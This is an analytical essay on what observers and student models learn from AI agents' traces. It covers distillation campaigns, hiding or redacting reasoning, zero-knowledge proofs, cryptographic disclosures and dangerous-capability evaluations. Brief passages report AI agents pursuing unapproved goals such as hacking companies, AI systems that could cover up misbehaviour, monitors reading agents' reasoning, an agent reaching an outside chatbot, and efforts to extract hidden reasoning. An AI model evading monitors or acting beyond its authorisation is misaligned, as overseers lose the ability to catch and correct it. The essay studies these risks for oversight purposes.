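Problems are harder to notice when a system learns through training than when it learns from a skill file, because a person can read the file and delete a dangerous passage, but nobody can check a model's weights by reading them. Training requires control over the student's weights, which is easy to get because many developers publish their models' weights.

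### How much of a skill the traces carry

In *REDACT*, Xu, He and Fung (2026) measured how much of a private skill file other agents can recover from traces. Their main concern was protecting companies' trade secrets. Their benchmark, CapTraceBench, has 75 long tasks in seven fields, including DNA sequence analysis, code review and the calibration of control systems. Its 154 skill files contain formulas, tool choices and rules of thumb that an agent could not get from the task's instructions alone.

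Six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google attempted the tasks, with five runs in each condition. Depending on the condition, they had no skill file, the original skill files, or only material from the traces of an agent that had used the original files. That material was either a new skill file that a single AI system had extracted from the traces, a file that several AI systems had refined together from successful and failed runs, or a selection of similar traces to serve as examples.

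The main measure gives partial credit for unfinished tasks. These are the average percentages of steps that the agents completed:

| Condition | Easy tasks | Medium tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skill file | 82.9 | 67.5 | 51.3 | 68.0 |
| Similar traces as examples | 85.0 | 70.9 | 58.1 | 71.8 |
| File extracted from traces | 85.6 | 74.2 | 57.8 | 73.5 |
| File refined by several AI systems | 85.1 | 73.0 | 61.8 | 73.7 |
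| Original skill file | 87.8 | 76.3 | 63.5 | 76.5 |

Xu and colleagues summarize such results as normalized skill transfer, which is the gain from the traces divided by the gain from the original skill:

normalized skill transfer = (score with traces − score without skill) / (score with original skill − score without skill)

Agents that had never seen the original files got about half to two-thirds of the benefit of having them. The share was about 65% for the extracted files, or (73.5 − 68.0) / (76.5 − 68.0), 67% for the refined files and 45% for the examples.

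The original files modestly raised the proportion of tasks that agents finished completely, from 45.2% to 58.1%. The extracted files gave part of that benefit, raising the proportion to 53.9%.

The ratio can also be misleading when the original file helps very little. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average score without a skill file. On the hard tasks, it completed 39.3% of the steps without a file, 43.5% with the original files and 48.8% with the refined ones, which gives a normalized skill transfer of 226%. There were only 17 hard tasks, so the larger gain from the refined files may be chance, or those files may have suited a weaker model better than the originals did.

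Traces helped more on harder tasks. They added 2.1 to 2.7 percentage points on easy tasks, where agents mostly knew what to do already, and 6.5 to 10.5 points on hard ones. More traces also helped. Claude Opus 4.6 finished 49.8% of the tasks with no skill file, 52.0% with one similar trace, and 57.5% with eight. An observer with access to a large archive may therefore learn more than one who sees a single run.

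The agents in these tests faced the same tasks that the traces came from. Xu and colleagues told the systems that wrote the files to extract reusable procedures instead of copying answers, but a threshold or formula that suits one task may be useless for another. In the program repair test, an agent read the trace and then tried to repair the same program. These results are good evidence that an AI observer can reproduce a procedure from a trace, but they don't show whether it could apply the procedure to a harmful task, or even to a different harmless one.

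Geng and colleagues' study of skill leakage came a little closer, because the 6.88-point gain from their reconstructed files was on other tasks of the same general kind, but those tasks were also harmless.

### From harmless lessons to harmful tasks

In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning a weaker model on harmless outputs from a safeguarded model raised the weaker model's score on hazardous chemistry. This closed about 40% of the gap between the weaker model and a stronger one without safeguards.

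This is the most direct evidence that refusing harmful requests doesn't by itself limit the ability an AI system passes on. Nobody asked the safeguarded model for anything dangerous, so it had nothing to refuse. Its safeguards still limited how much the weaker model learned, because harmful material would have taught it more. The 40% is a share of a difference in test scores, not the chance that someone using the weaker model would succeed in making anything. And because the weaker model learned from written answers, the result doesn't show whether it would have learned more from the trace of an agent at work.

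OpenAI has since compared training on summaries of a model's reasoning with training on the exact reasoning, in *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026). The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) gives the figures. The teacher, a model in the same class as GPT-6 Astra, worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity. OpenAI trained two identical copies of one model, one on the summaries customers see and the other on the exact reasoning, then gave both a small amount of reinforcement learning.

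OpenAI tested the students on two cybersecurity benchmarks. One of them, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws in software such as the programs that web browsers use. These are the students' scores, in percent, when they could use the most reasoning:

| Benchmark | Stage | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on exact reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
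| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | 30.6 | 38.4 |

The student trained on exact reasoning scored 9.8 points higher on one benchmark and 7.8 points higher on the other. OpenAI concluded that large amounts of exact reasoning can give a student skills that apply beyond the original work, even if all that work was permitted.

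This tests more directly than CapTraceBench whether an observer can put a harmless procedure to harmful use, since the lessons were in defence and at least one of the tests was in attack. But defence and attack are closely related. A defender often has to show that a flaw is real by demonstrating what an attacker could do with it, so defensive work may include a lot of practice in attacking. Like the locksmith and the burglar, the defender and the attacker need the same procedure, so this may be weak evidence about fields where harmless and harmful tasks have less in common.

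The result also depended on how much reasoning the students could use. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench, and the student trained on exact reasoning scored 13.6%. Raising the limit to about 520,000 tokens added 8.2 points to the first student's score and 22.4 points to the second's. Exact reasoning may have mainly taught the student how to work on a problem for a long time, for example by checking an idea and abandoning it when it fails. This would be a general skill rather than knowledge of software flaws, and summaries would tend to omit it.

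A student given a summary learns roughly what the teacher did, while a student given the exact reasoning sees how the teacher did it. This makes the comparison one of the few relevant to demonstration-based uplift. It isn't conclusive, because the exact reasoning is also much longer than a summary, and a long, careful explanation might have taught the student just as much. OpenAI is still testing whether the result holds for other students and other kinds of training.

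The difference that copied material makes to a student may not always last through reinforcement learning. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that, after reinforcement learning, students trained on easily obtained material improved as much as they would have from the full hidden reasoning. OpenAI's results are mixed. Reinforcement learning narrowed the difference between its students on SEC-bench Pro from 11.8 points to 7.8, but widened it on ExploitBench from 6.4 points to 9.8. OpenAI used only a little reinforcement learning, and a student that gets much more may depend less on what it first copied.

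### What the student already knew

A student's score can rise even if it has learned nothing new. Language models learn from enormous collections of text, so a student may already have knowledge it seldom uses, and training on a teacher's work might only prompt it to use that knowledge. Similarly, many of the people who read about the general and the fortress solved the medical problem only after a hint, although the hint added nothing to what they had read.

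If that is what usually happens, a trace teaches the student very little that it couldn't have learned from its own outputs. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, for example, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model, to teach financial reasoning to a less advanced American model. The student improved, but a student trained on its own outputs reached the same score.

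To find out what a teacher contributes, we should therefore compare two kinds of training:

teacher's contribution = score after training on the teacher's traces − score after equal training on the student's own successful traces

Suppose a student scores 20% at first, 30% after training on its own successful work and 36% after training on the teacher's. Its score rose by 16 points, but the teacher was responsible for only 6 of them.

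CapTraceBench has no such comparison, but two of its results are hard to explain if the traces merely prompted the agents to use what they already knew. The agents gained most on the hard tasks, where they were least competent. The advantage also disappeared when Xu and colleagues removed the important formulas, thresholds and tool choices from the traces, so the agents seem to have needed those particular details rather than just a reminder.

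OpenAI's comparison is harder to interpret. Both students were trained, so training in general cannot explain why one did better. But exact reasoning might have been better than summaries at teaching the student something new or at drawing out what it already knew. The large gains that came with longer reasoning fit both explanations.

A student that never solves a task has no successful traces of its own to learn from, so a teacher's traces are likely to matter much more. Yu and colleagues' finding about finance may therefore not apply to the hardest tasks, which include many of those that worry people most. In dangerous work, the objection should be strongest for routine steps that the student can already sometimes carry out.

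Training that only draws out an ability a model already has may still matter for safety. Kaunismaa and colleagues describe their result as eliciting capabilities, which suggests that the weaker model already had some of the knowledge. If its owner had no other way to get at that knowledge, the training made the model more dangerous. But if the owner could have drawn out the same knowledge by training the model on its own outputs, the teacher model provided no uplift.

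### Techniques and habits

A student may pick up its teacher's habits as well as its techniques, and the two create different dangers. Suppose an agent deletes old files without checking that a backup exists. A student that learns to do the same gains no new ability, since it could already delete files, but it may now destroy the work of a user who meant no harm. By contrast, a student that learns to find software flaws gains a new ability, and the danger depends mostly on who uses it.

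Models pick up some habits very easily from the traces they are trained on. Xu and colleagues planted harmless quirks in some of their traces so that the owner of a skill could later recognize a model trained on those traces. They trained two small models this way, then gave them tasks that included a trigger phrase. When the quirk was a fixed action, such as an unnecessary check of the computer's settings, the trained models performed it in at least 93.6% of runs. Without the training, the same models appeared to perform it in no more than 1.9%.

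The students were much less likely to copy quirks that depended on what had just happened. They repeated a check after a tool returned a result, or used a set phrase after an error, in only 16% to 32% of runs. Much of an agent's skill depends on circumstances in this way, such as rolling back a repair when the full set of tests fails. So does the unsafe habit of skipping a safety check when a job is running late. The results for fixed quirks therefore don't show that students copy everything they see. But the two models were far smaller than the leading ones, which may be better at learning when an action is appropriate.

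Yu and colleagues found that student models taught financial reasoning by DeepSeek V4 Flash did not pick up its censorship of subjects that are sensitive in China. On 76 pairs of questions, DeepSeek's censorship score was 45 percentage points higher on the sensitive questions than on the matching neutral ones. The students showed no more censorship than the American model they started from.

The most likely reason for the difference is that Xu and colleagues' traces displayed the quirks, while the finance lessons probably contained few examples of censorship. If so, developers could protect a student from many bad habits by leaving out the traces that show them. But this would work only for habits developers can recognize, and a long trace may contain signs of a habit that no reader would notice.

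A student model can also fail to learn its teacher's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, because traces of harmless work contain few refusals to copy. The student could therefore become better at dual-use work without becoming any more likely to refuse a harmful request. OpenAI, like Anthropic, gives this as a reason to worry about unauthorised copying, according to 日本時事新聞.

### Copying on a large scale

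Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own AI models, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that OpenAI and others sell business customers tools for doing it. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* distinguishes two common uses. A developer may want a broad supply of training material, or may want to transfer a specific skill, such as mathematical reasoning or coding, from a stronger model to a weaker one. Teaching a model a particular dual-use procedure would be a transfer of a specific skill.

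Companies object when others distill their models without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts with high confidence, partly through internet addresses and details that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Its post includes no reply from any of the three companies. Fortune (2026) questioned where illicit copying ends and standard industry practice begins.

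According to Anthropic, the campaigns targeted abilities that make a model useful as an agent, including coding and tool use. It said MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic within 24 hours of a new Claude model's release. In a later phase, Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

Refusals would have done little to stop any of this, because a safeguard that judges each request separately would allow them all. In its post, Anthropic includes a typical request, which asks for a careful data analysis with the reasoning spelled out, and acknowledges that it might seem harmless on its own. The request became suspicious only because tens of thousands of similar ones arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

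The campaigns are also indirect evidence about what student models learn. If Anthropic is right, three companies went to considerable trouble to get another model's work, although they could have trained their models on their own outputs for less money. They presumably expected the stronger model to add something, but they may also have wanted to save time, and Anthropic didn't say how much their models improved. It also didn't claim that the companies were looking for a dangerous technique. Any hazardous skill their models gained would have been a by-product of learning to program and use tools.

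In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a similar campaign, begun in early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. On July 24 and 25, more than 4,000 users made 16,000 attempts, though OpenAI's count doesn't show how many succeeded. OpenAI attributed the core of the campaign to people connected with Moonshot. By October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) had reported early evidence that new defences cut the amount of material such campaigns collect by around 90% to 99%. These defences target mass collection, so they would probably not catch someone who wanted only a few dozen traces of one kind of task, which might be enough to write a skill file.

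## Showing the steps, hiding them, or proving the result without them

AI companies fight mass copying partly by hiding their models' reasoning. Hiding the steps could also stop observers from learning a dangerous technique, perhaps more simply than any other method, but it would hide them from honest readers too. How much those readers lose depends on who they are and what they need to find out.

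### Who needs the steps

Users need to see the steps early enough to intervene. In the six-step repair, a programmer who saw that the agent was about to replace a function everywhere could have warned it that parts of the program would break. A researcher checking a result needs to know how the agent reached it, because an answer can be right by luck. The agent that looked for fabricated references named the right three, but only its trace showed that none of the prescribed lookups had worked.

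Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts both auditing whether an agent kept to the rules and investigating what happened when it didn't as oversight. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers can't yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended, so they typically have one AI agent monitor another. The monitor reads the other agent's actions and the reasoning it uses to plan them, so that it can stop that agent before it does harm.

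Several AI systems have recently pursued goals their supervisors would not have approved, such as hacking other companies. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, an article for METR, Rein (2026) says these systems left a great deal of evidence in reasoning traces and logs, which made their misbehaviour much easier to notice. He links to an OpenAI report about an agent that had reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the agent within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, and the run ended two and a half hours after that.

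Regulators and legislators usually need less detail. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) told a subcommittee that policymakers need reliable, factual information about what people have observed AI systems doing. An investigator's account can often provide that without including the exact commands.

A full trace serves all these readers, apart from gaps such as the inner workings of a helper script, but it also gives an observer the most to learn from. Few honest readers need the full trace, and hardly any need it to be public, so a developer can keep a complete record and show different parts to different people. Rein adds that a record helps only if the agent can't tamper with it, so he wants developers to protect the systems that store and display traces as carefully as any other critical security system.

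### Removing the technique and keeping the evidence

Xu and colleagues measured how much of a private skill leaks through traces, and also tried to stop the leak by rewriting the traces before release. A language model reads the task and the private skill file and lists the details worth protecting, such as formulas, thresholds, unusual choices of tool and ways of checking the work. A person removes duplicates from the list. A second model then rewrites the parts of the trace that reveal anything on it. If the agent tested a drug candidate against a secret threshold, for example, the second model might write only that the agent screened the candidate. It keeps the final output, the evidence of which tools the agent used and the order of events.

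They then repeated their tests with the redacted traces. This table gives the change in the percentage of steps that agents completed, compared with agents that had no skill file:

| Material from the traces | All tasks, full traces | All tasks, redacted traces | Hard tasks, full traces | Hard tasks, redacted traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File extracted by one AI system | +5.5 | −0.5 | +6.5 | +4.8 |
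| File refined by several AI systems | +5.7 | −1.7 | +10.5 | −1.4 |
| Similar traces as examples | +3.8 | −2.5 | +6.8 | −1.9 |

Across all tasks, agents did slightly worse with the redacted traces than with none. Normalized skill transfer, which had been between 45% and 67%, fell to −5.9% for the extracted files and lower for the others. The negative values may be due to chance, or the agents may have wasted effort on vague advice.

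The exception is the hard tasks, where redaction removed only about a quarter of the benefit and extracted files kept 4.8 of their original 6.5 points. With 17 hard tasks this could be chance, but difficult work is also where an observer has most to gain from a trace. Observers may also learn a little from a large archive of redacted traces. Claude Opus 4.6 finished 49.8% of the tasks with no skill file and 52.5% with eight redacted traces as examples, although the share of steps it completed barely changed.

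The redacted traces kept between 91.0% and 96.6% of the items an auditor would look for, such as final answers, tool names and the locations of the automatic checks. An auditor could still confirm that the agent had run the required checks in the right order. A researcher who suspected that the agent had used the wrong threshold would have more trouble checking, because the rewriter is supposed to remove thresholds. A trace rewritten after the run also doesn't help a user who wants to correct the agent during it.

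The method works only if the redactor knows what to protect. Xu and colleagues also had a model rewrite traces without the list of protected details. With Claude Opus 4.6, files extracted from those traces still provided 51.6% of the original skill's benefit, compared with −36.6% when the rewriter had the list. Even with the list, 29.4% of the protected details remained.

A company guarding a trade secret can write such a list because it owns the skill file. Someone trying to remove a dangerous technique from harmless work has no equivalent file and would have to recognize which ordinary-looking step matters to a harmful task that doesn't appear in the trace. Specialists could draw up lists for a few well-understood dangers, but a good list would itself be hazardous and would omit any danger they hadn't foreseen. Redaction is therefore more promising for trade secrets than for dual-use procedures,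 and among dual-use procedures, it is more promising for those that experts already worry about.

### Summaries in place of reasoning

A summary gives readers the outline of what an agent did, which is often all a busy user wants. It also leaves out much of the hesitation and checking that might teach an observer how to do the work. But readers have to trust the summary's author, which is usually another AI model.

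The big AI companies already show summaries instead of their models' reasoning. One reason is commercial, since Anthropic says copying lets a rival reach similar abilities "for a fraction of the development time and cost". The other is safety, since a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, shares this concern in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) and identifies reasoning as a prime target. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI worries about copied skills in biological research and in finding software flaws.

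Anthropic also mentions privacy. Because reasoning can contain private information, Anthropic encrypts it on several newer models and lets only the account that produced it, or a linked account, use it. If someone shares or leaks a transcript, readers see the messages and actions but not the reasoning, whether they are casual observers or a company training a rival model.

Both companies have evidence that student models learn less from summaries than from full reasoning. OpenAI found this in cybersecurity, at least when the students could think for a long time, and Anthropic found a similar difference in programming. According to 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a student trained on full reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Without the student's score before training, we can't tell how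 much the summaries still taught it.

Keeping reasoning hidden is harder than deciding to hide it. In autumn 2026 both companies strengthened their protections and reported large effects. OpenAI had six AI systems try to obtain hidden reasoning from its models, adapting to the models' replies and knowing only what an outside customer could see. These were their average success rates:

| What the attacking systems sought | GPT-6 Astra with its original protections | GPT-6.2 Astra with updated protections |
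|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning about the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The model changed along with the protections, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed. OpenAI trains its models to recognize and refuse attempts to obtain their reasoning. Separate classifiers check inputs and outputs, including the information an agent passes to its tools, since reasoning could leak there as well as through its written answers.

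Anthropic's reported reduction of 90% to 99% comes from actual campaigns, not a test. Anthropic can presumably count only the extraction it recognizes, so the true reduction may be smaller. Javaheri and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that any defence is probably ineffective if it leaves enough information to rebuild even approximate reasoning.

Honest customers also face problems. Developers often shorten or edit the earlier part of a long conversation so that an agent can keep working. With both companies' newest models, this can now make the agent lose its earlier reasoning. An OpenAI agent must then redo its reasoning, which costs more, takes longer and can produce worse answers. Both companies offer tools that shorten conversations without this problem. Anthropic says its classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, but it has charged for blocked requests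 since September 24, so customers may be charged for requests blocked by mistake. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI's report gives no comparable rate.

Distillers are paying customers, and Anthropic says it has also turned away meaningful revenue from them, trillions of tokens' worth. That makes the safety argument harder to dismiss as an excuse, although a company might give up some sales to keep its lead over rivals.

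These protections do little to hide the agent's actions. Someone watching a coding agent can usually still read its commands and their results, which may be enough to learn a short technical procedure.

### The objection from oversight

Critics object that hiding an agent's reasoning from copyists also hides it from the people responsible for the agent. Writing as someone who works with these systems, O'Shei (2026) argues in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that users pay for the reasoning and need it to follow what a complex agent is doing on its own. The reasoning isn't always reliable, he says, but it often contains the first sign that something is going wrong. Without it, users take longer to notice a faulty process and may have to clean up after a destructive action they could have prevented.

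The companies can answer that they can still monitor the reasoning themselves, as OpenAI did in the case Rein cites, but a company's monitor lacks some of the information the user has. It might not flag a plan to delete a folder of old results, even if a scientist needs those results for a paper. A summary of the reasoning might warn her in time, if the model that wrote it mentioned the folder.

Users can also watch what the agent does instead of reading its reasoning. This works well when an action is easy to undo, as in the program repair. When an action is irreversible, the user needs to know about it beforehand, so the agent could explain itself and ask for permission at that point, and keep the rest of its reasoning hidden.

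A model's reasoning may also become less useful for spotting trouble. AISI's pre-release tests of models indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. If reasoning becomes less informative, users lose less when companies hide it. But spotting trouble would also take more skill, which is a reason to let more independent experts see the reasoning.

### Letting a few outsiders see more

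A company can show sensitive material to an independent reviewer, who then shares an assessment of it with the public. METR has served as this kind of reviewer for Anthropic twice in recent months.

For their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers therefore learned of a problem they couldn't have found themselves, although they still can't examine the examples.

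In November METR published a second study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which it had access to internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. The observers in this case were rivals, who might learn from an account of Anthropic's research how to accelerate their own.

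METR disclosed the redactions, so readers know that its conclusion rests on evidence they can't see. They have to rely on METR's judgement and independence. That is harder when a company has a right of veto, because it could suppress a review without the public ever learning of it. Independent review is still much better than a company's unsupported word and needs no special technology, but the public has to trust the reviewer.

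### Proving a result without showing how

Sometimes people can check an agent's answer themselves without having to trust anyone. If an agent repairs a program, the program's owner can run the tests without knowing how the agent repaired it. An observer who sees only the finished program learns that a repair is possible and what it looks like. But many results are hard to check without the steps. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof, where removing steps to hinder someone copying the model would also spoil the proof for an honest researcher.

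A zero-knowledge proof convinces people that a claim is true without teaching them anything else, including the steps behind it. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced these proofs in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1985).

Suppose a locksmith wants to convince a customer that he can open a door without its key, but doesn't want her to see his method. The door blocks a ring-shaped corridor at the point furthest from the entrance. He walks in by the left or the right passage while she looks away. She then chooses a side at random and tells him to come out there. He can always obey if he can open the door. Otherwise, he succeeds only if he went in on the side she names, which happens half the time. Over 20 rounds, an impostor's chance of never failing is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. Quisquater, Guillou and colleagues told a similar story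 about a cave in *How to Explain Zero-Knowledge Protocols to Your Children* (1990).

The customer might film all 20 rounds in the hope of learning the method later. But two people who couldn't open the door could have made the same film, by repeating each round until he happened to come out on the right side and deleting the failures. Her film therefore can't contain anything about how to open the door. This is the idea behind the formal definition. A proof of a claim x is zero-knowledge if there is an efficient procedure S, which doesn't use the secret, such that

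S(x) ≈ View(x)

where View(x) is everything the observer sees during the proof, and ≈ means that no practical test can tell the two apart. If observers could have produced the whole transcript unaided, they have learned nothing from it beyond the truth of the claim. The passer-by who filmed the locksmith at work went home with a demonstration, whereas this customer goes home with a film that she could have faked.

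The film would not convince anyone who suspected the customer of helping to fake it. Modern versions solve this by generating the choices in a way the prover can't practically control, so anyone can check the proof later.

Security researchers have begun to use zero-knowledge proofs. A person who finds a flaw in a program could prove that it exists without revealing how to trigger it, which might push a slow software maker to fix the flaw without helping attackers exploit it. In *Cheesecloth* (2023), Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues produced such proofs for known flaws in real software, including Heartbleed, which affected a program that encrypts internet traffic.

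The most prominent example from 2026 concerns quantum computers, which could one day break much of today's cryptography. In March, Google's researchers estimated in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could break the type of cryptography that protects Bitcoin. Experts had thought this would take a much larger machine. The researchers kept their design for the main calculation secret and published a zero-knowledge proof that they had one of the stated size. The proof does not cover the engineering assumptions behind the figure of 500,000.

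In April the security company Trail of Bits published a proof that it had an even better design, although it had no such design. It had exploited mistakes in the program that Google used to check designs, as it explained in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*. The mathematics of the proof had worked as intended, but it guaranteed only that the program had accepted a secret design, not that the program was correct. Google corrected the program, and its own result stood.

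An agent could in principle use this technique to prove that its repaired program passes a set of tests without showing the program or the trace. This would suit a customer who cares only about a precisely stated result. It would be little help to a user who wants to correct the agent, and an auditor couldn't use it to check whether the agent followed rules that the claim doesn't include. For example, an agent that repaired the program but also deleted a colleague's files could still give a valid proof that the tests pass.

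### Two discoveries about cryptography

AI systems found two sets of weaknesses in cryptography in 2026, and their developers handled them in opposite ways.

Anthropic published the first on July 28, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. Its Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Finding the attack took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, which reduces the work needed to break them by far more than half. A key that would take 2¹²⁸ steps to break, for example, would take only 2⁶⁴ at half the strength, about 18 billion billion times fewer.

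Publishing the method let other cryptographers check it and look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. An observer could also learn the technique, but had no direct target for it because nobody was using HAWK.

On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* named no algorithms and gave no methods. They had told the US government first and had restricted internal access to the findings. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

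The two cases differ mainly because people were already relying on the cryptography in the second. HAWK's designers could withdraw it in a day, but replacing algorithms across the internet takes much longer than installing a patch. Coordinated disclosure is harder to apply when the repair could take years.

Defenders can act on the announcement even without a method. They know that the newer standards are unaffected, so they can switch without knowing which older algorithm is weak. Both companies moved their own switch forward to the first half of 2027. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch.

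Attackers also learn that such weaknesses exist and that AI models can find them, which may be enough to persuade them to look. In Bostrom's terms, this is an idea hazard. Since two companies found weaknesses separately, others with similar models might too. Statements about what is unaffected reassure users but also help attackers narrow their search. The companies ruled out the newer standards, and Bloomingbit (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

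Outsiders can't check the announcement themselves, but they don't have to rely on the two companies alone. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The agency is acting as a trusted reader, much as METR did for Anthropic.

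A zero-knowledge proof can hide only the method, and the claim itself may be sensitive. To prove they could break a particular algorithm, the companies would have to name it, or at least describe a group of algorithms that included it. Google didn't have this problem, because it was already well known that a large enough quantum computer would break elliptic-curve cryptography.

Goldwasser, who helped invent zero-knowledge proofs, responded in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, withholding the method only delays its discovery by others, and how much the delay helps depends on how quickly people replace the weak algorithms.

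## What safety evaluations measure, and whether they count what observers learn

Knowing how much observers learn from an agent's work would make it easier to decide how much of that work to show. AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, and publish many of the results in documents called system cards. Most of these tests measure what a model can do, what it refuses to do, or what people can do with its help. They don't include people who only watch an agent work.

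### Who does the task and who might learn

This table compares the main kinds of test with one that would measure what observers learn:

| Test | Who might learn something | What they see | Is the task harmless? | What evaluators score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge benchmark | Nobody; the model takes an exam | Only the model sees the questions | Usually, though the subject may be sensitive | Correct answers |
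| Refusal test | Nobody; the model responds to requests | Only the model sees the requests | Some requests are harmful and some are not | Whether the model refuses the harmful ones and helps with the rest |
| Harmful task for an agent | Nobody; the agent does the task | Only the agent sees its tools and their results | No, though the setting is usually a simulation | Whether the agent refuses, and how far it gets if it doesn't |
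| Human uplift trial | A person with access to AI | The AI's answers to that person's questions | Often a harmless stand-in, sometimes a written plan for something harmful | What people achieve with AI, compared with people without it |
| Test of observers | A person or AI system that only watches | The trace of a permitted task | The task they watch is harmless | What they can do afterwards, compared with someone who had another source of help |

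Knowledge benchmarks are the simplest safety evaluations. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, covers practical laboratory problems, and Zhang and colleagues note that one model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on it by 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, public benchmarks are the most common biology tests in recent model cards, but models have quickly reached high scores on all of them. The implications for misuse risk are unclear because an exam leaves out much of the complexity of real work. A high score shows that a model has knowledge it could pass on, but the test doesn't measure whether anyone learns it from the model.

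Refusal tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests and doesn't refuse harmless ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says the model rarely refused benign requests but did slightly worse than its predecessor on harmful ones, mainly those about illegal substances. Such tests count helping with a permitted task as the right response, so an agent that flawlessly demonstrates a dual-use procedure while doing permitted work would get a perfect score.

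Tests of agents are closer to the work that observers might see. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it adds for customers. The model helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Another test scored how well a version with reduced safety training could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. These scores describe only the agent, so they would be the same no matter how many people watched it work.

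Evaluators keep the traces from such tests, and some read them carefully. The UK AI Security Institute analysed 6,390 transcripts of nine models attempting 71 hacking exercises ten times each. It did so because the usual score, the proportion of exercises a model solves, measures what an agent achieved but not how. The analysis showed that one model had refused to engage in at least 30% of its attempts, so its low score was a poor measure of its ability. Because the exercises were practice puzzles, the transcripts are good examples of harmless work that uses an attacker's methods. Evaluators could test what observers learn by giving novices some of the transcripts and then setting them new exercises.

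Human uplift trials are the only common kind of test with a human learner. But the participants choose their own questions and get answers, while an observer can learn only from what the agent happened to show.

### What the companies' documents describe

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists several kinds of biology test. In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model for dangerous help. The card also lists two uplift trials, one about a virology procedure and the other about a catastrophic scenario, and a set of automated tests.

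Anthropic uses the results to decide whether a model has crossed either of two thresholds, one for help with known chemical and biological weapons and one for help with new ones. MCNAIR, in a review of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1, points out that the company already treats several models as able to give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with known weapons. Its assessments therefore now focus on whether a model can replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work.

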